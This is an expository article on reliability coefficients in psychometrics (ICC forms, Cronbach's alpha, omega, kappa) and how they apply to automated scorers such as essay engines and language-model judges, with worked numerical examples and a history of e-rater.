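# Reliability in Measurement Theory and Its Application to Automated Scores

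## What reliability means and the three ways to estimate it

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the people or things being measured rather than measurement error. It ranges from 0, where the variation is entirely error, to 1, where the scores contain no error. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology and statistics that deals with tests, questionnaires and ratings, developed the idea for school exams and mental tests. It applies equally to an essay grade from a computer program or the mark one language model gives another model's answer.

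Researchers cannot observe measurement error directly, but they can measure again and see how closely the results agree. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test, or raters.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that independent measurements of the same mental ability in the same people did not correlate perfectly, and that this inconsistency must also lower the measured correlation between any two abilities. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates classical test theory, the framework of most reliability coefficients, to Spearman's correction for this effect. In 1910 Spearman and William Brown, apparently independently, published a formula for estimating reliability from the two halves of a single test, which Brown proved in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation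 of Mental Abilities*. In 1937 Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson based the estimate on individual items instead of halves. Louis Guttman generalized their result in 1945, and the general version became well known as coefficient alpha after Lee Cronbach's 1951 article.

### True scores and errors

Classical test theory starts from one equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

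X = T + E

The true score is the average score that an essay, student or model would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. The error is the difference between one score and that average, so errors average to zero by definition.

The word "true" in "true score" is misleading. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, reject the "platonic" reading, on which the true score would be the definitive value of whatever the test is meant to measure. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, go further and derive central results of the theory without assuming that true scores match any psychological attribute, or even that any measurement is repeated. The older definition, based on repetition, is probably more useful for automated scores because it requires us to specify what counts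 as a repetition. Under either definition, if a program gives an essay 55 every time it runs, then 55 is the true score of that essay on that program, even if every competent teacher would give it 80.

The theory makes two assumptions about errors. They do not correlate with true scores, so strong essays are no luckier on average than weak ones. And the errors in one measurement do not correlate with the errors in the next. From the first assumption it follows that the variances add up:

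var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability is then the part of the total that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Suppose a rater marks a large batch of essays on a 100-point scale, and the scores have a true-score variance of 80 and an error variance of 20. The observed variance is 100, and the reliability is 80/100 = 0.80.

A real researcher has only the observed scores and cannot compute var(T). The way round this is a parallel measurement, meaning one with the same true scores and the same error variance as the original. Write the two sets of scores as X = T + E and X′ = T + E′. Their covariance breaks into four terms: the covariance of T with itself, of T with E′, of E with T, and of E with E′. Under the two assumptions the last three are zero, which leaves var(T). Both sets have the same standard deviation, so turning the covariance into a correlation means dividing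 by var(X):

corr(X, X′) = var(T) / var(X)

The correlation between two parallel measurements is the reliability of either one. In the essay example it comes to 80/100 again.

Most problems with reliability coefficients arise at this step. If the two errors are positively correlated, their covariance is added to the numerator and counted as true-score variance. If the rater in the example marks the whole batch again while still remembering some of the first marks, the errors might have a covariance of 10. The correlation would then rise to 0.90, although the rater had not become any better at marking.

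### The standard error, and why the group matters

A reliability coefficient has no units and gives no direct idea of how wrong a single score might be. For that there is the standard error of measurement, the standard deviation of the errors:

SEM = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. If the errors are roughly normal, about two thirds of the essays get a score within 4.5 points of their true score. Comparisons between essays are less certain because both scores contain error. For two essays with the same true score, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so a gap of 5 points is weak evidence that one is better. Lee and Harris add that the size of the error usually varies along the scale, so the overall figure is an average and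 may not hold near a pass mark.

If the same rater scores a more uniform batch, such as the essays of one selective class, the true-score variance might be only 20. The rater is as careful as before, so the error variance is still 20, but the observed variance drops to 40 and the reliability to 20/40 = 0.50. The standard error is still √40 × √0.50, or about 4.5 points.

A reliability coefficient therefore depends on both the scorer and the population. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, make this point about questionnaires that patients fill in during drug trials. A low coefficient may only mean that the study's patients all scored in a narrow part of the scale, even if nothing is wrong with the questionnaire.

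The opposite mistake is to estimate reliability on a more varied group than the one the scores will be used for. It is probably more common, and it makes the scores look more reliable than they will be in use. An essay-scoring program tested on a pool of essays by nine-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds will easily get a high coefficient, but that coefficient is of little use to a teacher of fifteen-year-olds. The same applies to a judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. A judge may separate good chatbots from bad ones very consistently and still be close to useless for ranking the best five.

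### Three ways to repeat a measurement

Lee and Harris hold that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. The investigator decides which conditions may change from one repetition to the next. Conditions that change and push scores up or down haphazardly become part of the error, E, while conditions that stay fixed become part of the true score, T, even if they have nothing to do with the quality the investigator wants to measure. Psychometricians mostly choose among three designs.

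| Design | What the researcher repeats | What becomes error | What passes as true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The whole test, with the same people on another occasion | Mood, health, luck on the day | Quirks of the particular questions; answers that people remember; the rater's taste, if the same rater marks both times |
| Inter-rater | Only the scoring, with another rater and the same responses | Differences between raters in taste and attention | The writer's good or bad day; a lucky topic; prejudices that all the raters share |
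| Internal consistency | Parts of the test within one sitting, each part serving as a small test | Luck with particular questions | The day; the rater's general impression of the person |

Test-retest reliability assumes that people have not really changed between tests. Qin and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that defines it as the stability of scores over a period in which the patient's condition should stay the same. That period is hard to choose. Kuder and Richardson wrote in 1937 that people remember their answers, which makes the coefficient too high, and that waiting longer does not help because people then develop at different rates.

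Truman Kelley, another early theorist, had already objected to giving the same test twice and wanted a second form instead, similar to the first in type and difficulty but worded differently. Lee and Harris call the estimate a coefficient of stability when one form is given twice, a coefficient of equivalence when two forms are given close together, and a coefficient of stability and equivalence when two forms are given some days apart. The last is usually the lowest because both the questions and the day vary, and Lee and Harris note that investigators often prefer it for that reason.

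Researchers estimate inter-rater reliability by having different raters score the same responses. They disagreed about what it means almost from the start. Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both mental and physical characteristics. Spearman corrected the mental figure for measurement error and arrived at 0.8. By Traub's account, Pearson was furious. Spearman had relied on pairs of observers whose ratings correlated at 0.58 in one case and 0.22 in another, and Pearson replied that a correlation as low as 0.22 meant incompetent observers, poor instructions, or a characteristic that invites guessing. When raters disagree, whether they are human or automated, researchers still have to choose among much the same explanations, and they can't tell which is right from the coefficient alone.

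Internal consistency is popular because it needs only one sitting. The researcher splits the test, say into odd and even questions, and correlates the halves. A ten-question test can be halved in 126 ways, each with its own correlation, so Kuder and Richardson sought a single figure computed from all the items. Cronbach's alpha, whose formula comes with the worked ratings in the next section, does the same for items with any scoring scale. Lee and Harris call the treatment of test parts as repetitions "somewhat contrived". In their example, an investigator wants to know whether candidates for a degree program would keep their rank order with other questions, possibly on another day, but reports alpha from a single sitting. One sitting can't show how the candidates' performance varies from day to day, so the investigator underestimates the error and overestimates the reliability.

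This seems to contradict a theorem, defended by Sijtsma and colleagues, that alpha can never exceed the reliability. The theorem holds whenever the errors on different items are uncorrelated. A headache makes a candidate do worse on all the items at once, so if it counts as error, the item errors correlate and the condition fails. If the investigator counts the headache as part of that day's true score, the theorem holds, but alpha is then a lower bound on the reliability of performance on that day.

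A hypothetical exam with several essay questions makes the designs easier to compare. Its total score variance is 100, of which 60 comes from lasting differences in writing skill, 20 from the student's form on the day, 12 from the fit between the student's style and the particular rater's taste, and 8 from luck with the questions.

- Test-retest, with the same questions and rater on another day: only the 20 becomes error, and the coefficient is 0.80.
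- Inter-rater, with the same answers and a new rater: only the 12 becomes error, and the coefficient is 0.88.
- Internal consistency, from one sitting and one rater: only the 8 becomes error, and the coefficient is 0.92.
- New questions, a new day and a new rater all at once: 0.60.

Most people who use exam results want to generalize over all of these conditions, so they need the last figure. A study that reports "a reliability of 0.92" without naming the design could easily lead them to think the scores are much more reliable for this purpose than they are. Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical model, estimates such components together from one data set.

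### What a longer test buys

Splitting a test in half creates a problem of its own, since the correlation between the halves is the reliability of a half-length test. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to full length. Let the halves be X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, where the true scores have variance t and each error has variance e. The reliability of one half is

r = t / (t + e)

Adding the halves gives 2T + E₁ + E₂. Doubling the true score multiplies its variance by four, to 4t. The two errors are independent of each other, so their variances merely add, to 2e. The reliability of the whole is therefore

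4t / (4t + 2e) = 2t / (2t + e)

Dividing top and bottom by (t + e) turns the numerator into 2r and the denominator into 1 + r:

reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

A half-test reliability of 0.60 gives a full-test reliability of 1.20/1.60 = 0.75. The same reasoning gives a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for a test k times as long as one with reliability r.

The formula can also predict how reliability would change with more questions or more raters. If one rater's scores have an inter-rater reliability of 0.60, the average of two raters should reach 0.75, of three about 0.82, and of six 0.90. Twelve raters would raise it only to about 0.95. Averaging helps because adding scores together increases the signal faster than the noise.

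Reliability grows with added parts as the formula predicts only if the parts are parallel and their errors are independent. Sijtsma and colleagues note that exact parallelism is a very restrictive condition, but they also cite work on other conditions under which the formula does reasonably well. Independence is the harder requirement for automated scorers, because two runs of the same program may share all their errors, whereas two teachers who trained in the same department may share only some. If a program always returns the same score, averaging ten runs gives no more information than one run.

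### Rescoring is not retesting

Rescoring means running the same scorer again on the same responses, which takes almost no effort when scoring is automated. Retesting means scoring a new response from the same person or system. People sometimes report both as "test-retest reliability", although the two estimates can be as far apart as 1 and 0.

The human equivalent of rescoring is a teacher marking the same pile of essays in March and again in May. This shows how consistently the teacher marks, but not how consistently the students write. Under the *Testing Standards*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association, and the National Council on Measurement in Education, test developers should report both how consistently raters score and how consistently the same examinee performs over repeated measurements whenever scoring involves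 judgment.

A deterministic program, one that always returns the same output for the same input, automatically has perfect rescoring reliability. For example, a program might use fixed arithmetic to convert the characters of each essay into an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. If it scores the same thousand essays twice, the two sets of scores will correlate at exactly 1.00. But if the same students each write a second essay, their first and second scores will correlate at about zero, because the arithmetic is unrelated to anything the students carry from one essay to the next. In classical terms, each essay's true score in the rescoring study is its arbitrary number. These numbers differ from essay to essay, so all the observed variance is true-score variance and none is error variance.

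Part of the confusion is over the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. The object is the essay in a rescoring study and the writer in a retesting study. A school can use the rescoring figure to judge whether a pupil would get the same grade for the same paper tomorrow, but it needs the retesting figure to place the pupil in a class.

Kuder and Richardson's worry about memory does not apply directly to a scoring program, which normally keeps nothing from its previous run. But the program repeats all of its earlier mistakes, while a rater who remembers some old marks repeats only some. Many language models are a partial exception because they pick their words partly at random and so may score the same essay differently on two runs. Switching that randomness off will push the rescoring coefficient toward 1 but may not improve any of the scores.

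### Bias, and the difference between reliability and validity

Retesting also cannot detect a constant error. Suppose a program gives every essay 8 points less than the human raters would. Subtracting 8 from every score lowers the mean but leaves every variance and covariance unchanged. In the first example, the true-score variance is still 80, the observed variance is still 100 and the reliability is still 0.80. The theory defines a true score as an average over repetitions, so a penalty that applies at every repetition is part of the true score.

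Astronomers met this problem before psychologists did. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant, Kinnebrook, whose timings of the movement of stars had come to differ from Maskelyne's by almost a second. Traub, who retells the story, observes that a steady difference between two observers is systematic error and falls outside reliability theory. The theory does cover fluctuations in that difference, which the astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found.

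A constant bias doesn't affect a ranking, but with a pass mark of 50 it fails everyone whom the human raters would have scored between 50 and 58. Qin and colleagues recommend that test-retest studies use a version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when the group mean shifts. They want to detect such shifts because a group of stable patients who all score higher the second time may have learned the questionnaire.

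A bias that differs from one essay to another does more damage, and it can raise the reliability coefficient. Suppose the true scores of the rater with a true-score variance of 80 exactly match the quality of the writing. A program replaces the rater, with the same random error variance of 20, but it also rewards length, which varies independently of quality and adds a variance of 25. The program rewards length at every run and on every new essay by a student who habitually writes long, so the 25 counts as true-score variance. Reliability rises from 80/100 = 0.80 to 105/125 = 0.84, while the correlation between the scores and the actual quality falls from 0.89 to 0.80. Lee and Harris state the general rule that bias can reduce validity without reducing reliability, and that bias that varies from person to person, if it affects the coefficient at all, counts as true-score variance and raises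 it.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. Low reliability limits validity, but reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. If the errors are random, scores cannot correlate with any outside measure more strongly than the square root of their reliability, which is 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80 and 0.71 for a reliability of 0.50.

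Spearman's 1904 correction follows from the same algebra. The observed correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This matters when someone checks an automated scorer against human raters. If a deterministic program's scores correlate at 0.90 with the human true scores (the averages over endlessly many raters), and a single rater has a reliability of 0.60, the program's scores will correlate at only about 0.70 with that rater's, since 0.90 × √0.60 ≈ 0.70. The whole drop comes from noise in the rater's scores.

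## Six people rated by four judges: how the coefficients are computed

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual reliability coefficient for numerical scores from several raters. It is really a family of formulas, which can give very different values for the same ratings. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, showed how different with a small table in which four human raters, whom they call judges, score six targets. Six formulas from the family gave values between 0.17 and 0.91. Shrout and Fleiss never specify the targets, so one may as well picture six job candidates marked out of 10. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*, a handbook chapter on rater agreement, prints the scores with their averages:

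| Candidate | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The raters broadly agree on who is good. Every rater gives Candidate 5 the highest score or a tie for the highest. But Rater 1 scores more than five points higher on average than Rater 2, and the six coefficients differ mostly because their formulas treat this gap differently.

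### Splitting up the variation

Analysis of variance divides the variation in the table into parts. The squared distances of the scores from the overall average of 5.29 add up to 168.96. Differences between the candidates' averages account for 56.21 of this, and differences between the raters' averages account for 97.46. The remaining 15.29 is the residual, which neither set of averages explains. Candidate 2 averages 3, and Rater 4 scores about 1.4 points above the overall average, so the expected score for that pairing is about 4.4. Rater 4 gave a 2, and that one score accounts for over a third of the residual.

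Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent differences that went into it, gives a mean square:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between candidates (BMS) | 56.21 | 5 | 11.24 |
| Within candidates (WMS) | 112.75 | 18 | 6.26 |
| – between raters (JMS) | 97.46 | 3 | 32.49 |
| – residual (EMS) | 15.29 | 15 | 1.02 |

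The within-candidates row is the sum of the two rows below it.

Mean squares still mix several sources. Residual noise alone would spread the candidates' averages a little, so BMS contains the residual variance plus four times the true variance between candidates, once for each rater. Subtracting the noise and dividing gives the separate variances:

- candidates: (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56
- raters: (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.24
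- residual: 1.02

Differences in rater severity (the tendency to score the same responses lower than other raters do) therefore contribute twice as much variance as real differences between candidates.

### Six coefficients from one table

Shrout and Fleiss define every ICC as the correlation between two measurements of the same target. In their notation, the first number in brackets identifies the statistical model, and the second is the number of ratings that go into each score.

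| Form | Formula for this table | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + 3 WMS) | 4.98 / 30.03 | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + 3 EMS + 4(JMS − EMS)/6) | 10.22 / 35.28 | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + 3 EMS) | 10.22 / 14.30 | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,4) | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 4.98 / 11.24 | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,4) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/6) | 10.22 / 16.49 | 0.62 |
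| ICC(3,4) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 10.22 / 11.24 | 0.91 |

A researcher has to make three choices to pick a row.

The one-way model, model 1, fits a study in which different raters score each person. A University of Vermont page on the same data gives the example of college applicants from different schools, each rated by four of their own teachers. A high average could then come from a strong applicant or from generous teachers, so the within-person mean square (WMS) counts both rater severity and the residual as error. For the six candidates, the one-way model gives a true variance of only (11.24 − 6.26) / 4 = 1.24, about half the 2.56 above. Subtracting WMS is meant to remove the extra spread that strict and generous sets of raters would add to the averages, but the same four raters scored all six candidates, so the averages contain no such spread. Shrout and Fleiss warn that ICC(1,1) underestimates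 reliability on data like these.

**Random or fixed raters.** In model 2 the raters are a random sample from a larger population, and the researcher wants to generalize to other raters from that population. In model 3 the four raters are the only ones of interest. Shrout and Fleiss tied this choice to the treatment of differences in rater severity, which count as error in their model 2 but not in their model 3. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022) argues that many methodologists still confuse the two questions, although McGraw and Wong separated them in 1996. In McGraw and Wong's notation, ICC(A,1) measures agreement and ICC(C,1) measures consistency, whether the raters are random or fixed.

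Ten Hove and colleagues also argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, can hardly imagine a clinical study concerned only with particular examiners. An automated scorer is probably the most plausible exception. A school that buys one essay-scoring program has no interest in a population of programs, at least until the vendor releases a new version.

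**One rating or the average of four.** The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one rating, in the upper half of the table, into the reliability of the average of four, in the lower half. For model 2 it gives 4 × 0.29 / (1 + 3 × 0.29) = 0.62. The right row depends on whether the researcher will later use single ratings or averages. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The investigator correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of all 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

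The formula can also be solved for the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R. If one rater has reliability r, that number is R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). Reaching 0.80 takes ten raters if r is 0.29 and two if r is 0.71. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval for r, which gives a larger number of raters. With six candidates that interval is wide, and for ICC(3,1) the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. For a fixed number of ratings, AgreeStat recommends adding subjects rather than raters once there are about five raters, so with 140 ratings, 5 raters and 28 subjects are better than 10 raters and 14 subjects.

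### Consistency and agreement

The step from 0.29 to 0.71 is entirely a matter of severity. The numerator of ICC(2,1) is the same as that of ICC(3,1), and only the denominator changes:

ICC(2,1) = 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) = 0.29

ICC(3,1) = 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = 0.71

ICC(3,1) measures consistency, the degree to which the raters order and space the candidates in the same way. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, the degree to which one rater could replace another without changing the scores. If the pass mark were 5, Rater 1 would pass all six candidates, Rater 4 five, Rater 3 three, and Rater 2 one.

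Whether a difference in severity between raters matters depends on who scores whom. If one rater, or the same panel, scores every candidate and the employer hires the best two, severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change who is hired. If the employer divides sixty candidates among the four raters and pools the scores, candidates assigned to Rater 2 are at a disadvantage. In the 1970s John Bartko held that consistency was never an appropriate concept of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss called this restriction unwarranted and gave a counterexample in which one set of judges rates everybody and the researcher correlates their average with another variable. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the consistency coefficient is the right one there. The example disproves Bartko's general claim, but it covers only designs in which nobody's score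 depends on which rater they are assigned.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest that researchers compute all three single-score coefficients instead of choosing a model first. If the three are nearly equal, the judges have no systematic differences and the one-way ICC is enough. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is bias, and researchers should report both. The ratio of JMS to EMS tests for this bias. It is about 32 for the six candidates, and without bias it would exceed 3.3 only one time in twenty.

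Królikowska and colleagues recommend adding the limits of agreement that Bland and Altman proposed in 1986, which show how large the disagreements are in points. The limits are the average difference between two raters, plus and minus two standard deviations of the differences. For Raters 3 and 4, AgreeStat gives limits of −1.2 to 5.8, with Rater 4 scoring 2.3 points higher on average. On a ten-point scale, an employer might find that range more useful than any of the six coefficients.

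### Cronbach's alpha is one of the six

For k items whose scores the researcher adds up, Cronbach's alpha is

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Suppose the four raters are four questions on a test. The variances of their columns are 2.67, 2.70, 2.67 and 6.27, which add up to 14.30. The candidates' row totals are 24, 12, 26, 16, 30 and 19, with a variance of 44.97. Then

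alpha = 4/3 × (1 − 14.30 / 44.97) = 0.91

Cronbach's alpha for these ratings exactly equals ICC(3,4), because the variance of the totals always equals k × BMS and the column variances always add up to BMS + (k − 1) × EMS. Putting these into the formula for alpha gives (BMS − EMS) / BMS, which is the formula for ICC(3,k). Shrout and Fleiss note this equivalence and add that for yes-or-no ratings the same formula gives the older Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20.

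Internal consistency and inter-rater reliability can therefore be computed with the same arithmetic, but the coefficient's meaning depends on whether the columns hold questions or raters. Ignoring differences between column averages is usually harmless for questions, since everyone answers the same hard and easy ones. For raters, it hides differences in severity, so a panel with an alpha of 0.91 could include one member who would pass everybody and another who would pass almost nobody.

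A high alpha also does not show that the columns measure one thing. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, point out that alpha depends only on the average covariance between items, and very different patterns of covariance can have the same average. Suppose a test has twenty items in two sets of ten, with correlations of 0.5 within each set and zero between the sets. Its alpha is 0.86, although it measures two unrelated things.

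### McDonald's omega and the dispute over alpha

Alpha equals the reliability only under a strict condition called essential tau-equivalence, in which the true scores on any two items differ by the same constant for everyone. For raters, this means they can differ only in severity and random error. Otherwise, as long as errors on different items are uncorrelated, alpha is lower than the reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the extreme example of a "test" that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. A repeat measurement would give nearly the same totals, so the reliability is close to 1, but the three parts hardly correlate, so alpha is close to 0.

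McDonald's omega allows for items of unequal quality. The researcher fits a factor model, in which each item reflects a common factor to a degree called its loading, λ. For standardized items,

omega = (sum of λ)² / ((sum of λ)² + sum of (1 − λ²))

Trizano-Hermosilla and Alvarado (2016), in *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions*, simulated a six-item test with loadings of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The loadings sum to 3.3, which squared is 10.89, and the error variances sum to 4.01, so omega is 10.89 / 14.90 = 0.73. Alpha for the same items is 0.72, a small difference given how much the loadings vary. Both coefficients were much less accurate when all the items had skewed distributions, as real test items often do. With 1,000 simulated respondents, alpha was about 0.13 too low and omega about 0.12 too low.

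Revelle and Zinbarg (2008), in *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb*, conclude from the gap that alpha is the wrong coefficient for how well a test measures one concept, and they recommend a version of omega. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that no model fits real data exactly, and that a figure slightly too low is a useful restraint on researchers who want a high one. They add that lower bounds that are closer to the reliability in theory can do worse in practice. In simulations by Oosterwijk and colleagues, 78% to 100% of the sample estimates of two such bounds were above the true reliability.

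Omega also has a limitation. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* cautions that it approximates the reliability only if the one-factor model is acceptable for the data. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, rejects the claim that alpha assumes a single factor or equal loadings. It argues that alpha requires only that the items represent the wider domain of possible items.

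Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, discussed three replies to their defence. Eunseong Cho wanted unbiased estimates rather than low ones. Peter Bentler stressed that alpha from a small sample can exceed the true reliability, which Sijtsma and Pfadt accept. Jules Ellis showed that if alpha is 0.90 in the whole population, the reliability lies between 0.90 and 1, and that this range cannot be narrowed within classical theory without further assumptions. Ellis preferred to read alpha as an estimate of how well the items represent a whole domain, which is close to the view in *To Check or Not to Check?*.

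For automated scores, the disagreement over correlated errors matters more than the one over unequal loadings. Unequal loadings lower alpha by about 0.01 in the six-item example, while shared errors can inflate it by much more. As with the candidate's headache, the question is whether a shared influence counts as error or as part of the true score. Critics count it as error, so alpha can exceed the reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt count it as part of the true score, which preserves the theorem that alpha is a lower bound on reliability. Their answer is little help to someone who wants to know whether a new panel would give the same scores, because prejudices shared by the present panel raise alpha.

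### Kappa for categories

Many raters only sort responses into categories. Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 items:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A rejects | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 items, so the observed agreement is 0.90. But each accepts 93% of the items, and two raters who accepted 93% at random would often agree as well. They would both accept 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 of the items and both reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005, for a chance agreement of 0.870. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

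kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) ≈ 0.23

This result occurs because one category is much more common than the other. If both raters had accepted 45 items, both had rejected 45, and each had accepted 5 that the other rejected, the observed agreement would again be 0.90, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Some researchers therefore consider kappa unfair to raters whose items fall mostly in one category, and Gwet's coefficients estimate chance agreement differently for this reason.

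The low kappa is still informative. Of the seven items Rater A rejects, Rater B rejects only two. A program that accepted everything would agree with Rater A on 93 items, more than Rater B does, but its kappa would be exactly 0. Anyone who reports only percentage agreement could prefer that program to a second human rater. But a kappa based on so few rejections is unstable. If the raters had both rejected 4 items and each had accepted 4 alone, agreement would be 0.92 and kappa would be 0.46, so changing two items would double kappa. As with a narrow range of patients in a clinical trial, a low coefficient may reflect the sample more than the raters.

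Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. For ordered categories such as essay grades, researchers use weighted versions, most often quadratic weighted kappa.

Fleiss' kappa, also by Joseph Fleiss, extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters accept an item, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores 0.33. Chance agreement is computed from the category shares pooled across all raters. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own shares instead, so it is somewhat higher when two raters differ in severity.

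Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, starts from disagreement:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers, once the researcher has chosen how to measure the distance between two values. It also corrects for small samples. For the 100 items, alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

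For the job candidates, with squared differences as the distance, the average squared difference is 12.53 between two scores of the same candidate and 14.69 between any two scores in the table. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 12.53 / 14.69 = 0.15. This is close to the one-way ICC of 0.17 because both coefficients treat the raters as interchangeable and count differences in their severity as error. Cronbach's alpha for the same table is 0.91. It is higher mostly because it ignores differences in severity, and partly because it describes the average of four raters. If a paper reports "alpha" for a set of ratings without specifying which alpha it is, the value is nearly impossible to interpret.

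### Where 0.70 comes from

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.70 acceptable, citing Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. The 1978 edition suggested 0.70 for the early stages of research, about 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on individual scores. Many later users applied the 0.70 figure without limiting it to early-stage research. The usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called their divisions arbitrary.

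Sijtsma and Pfadt describe the standards for minimum reliability as "quite vague", and Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on the intended use. A reliability of 0.70 means a standard error of measurement of 0.55 standard deviations. This much error may be fine for comparing the averages of two large groups, but it is too much for deciding which of two similar candidates to hire.

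A threshold also does little to restrain a researcher who can choose the coefficient. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the same data set can be labeled anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on that choice. With the six candidates and a threshold of 0.70, a researcher who reports ICC(3,1) passes with 0.71, and one who reports ICC(2,4) fails with 0.62, even though ICC(2,4) describes the average of four raters and ICC(3,1) describes a single rater.

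## Essay-scoring engines compared with human raters

Researchers have compared computer programs with human raters on student essays since the 1960s. They have mostly asked whether a program's scores agree with a human rater's as closely as a second human's do. Such agreement helps in deciding whether a program can replace a rater, but it does not show how reliably the program's scores measure a student's writing ability.

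### From Page's program to a second rater

In 1966 the education researcher Ellis Page presented a program whose essay scores looked no different from a human rater's. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) starts its history of such programs, or essay engines, with Page's. A human rater judges qualities such as fluency or diction directly, whereas the engines, which did not understand the essays, measured features that tend to go with those qualities. Page later called the qualities "trins", for intrinsic, and the measurable substitutes "proxes", for approximations. To build an engine, developers typically took a few hundred essays on one topic, had as many people as possible score them, and used a statistical procedure to find the mix of proxes that best predicted the human scores.

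Several rival engines appeared in the 1990s. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, introduced e-rater in February 1999 to score essays on the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004) describes the routine the GMAT already used for human raters, in which two people scored each essay and a third joined in if their scores differed by more than a point. E-rater could replace one of the first two raters. Keeping a human in the pair partly answered critics who rejected any grade from a machine that cannot appreciate an essay.

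Developers judged engines as they would judge a second human rater, and usually found that an engine agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Attali and Burstein (2006) consider this evidence insufficient. They point out that an engine that only counts words agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, yet is clearly not a valid measure of writing.

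### What e-rater V.2 computes

Version 2 of e-rater replaced dozens of features with ten:

| Group | Features | What the engine measures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Errors per word, on a logarithmic scale |
| Structure | Organization, development | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan; the average length of its parts |
| Words | Vocabulary, word length | How rare the words are; how long they are |
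| Topic | Two vocabulary comparisons | Which score level's essays use the most similar words; how similar the words are to those of the best essays |

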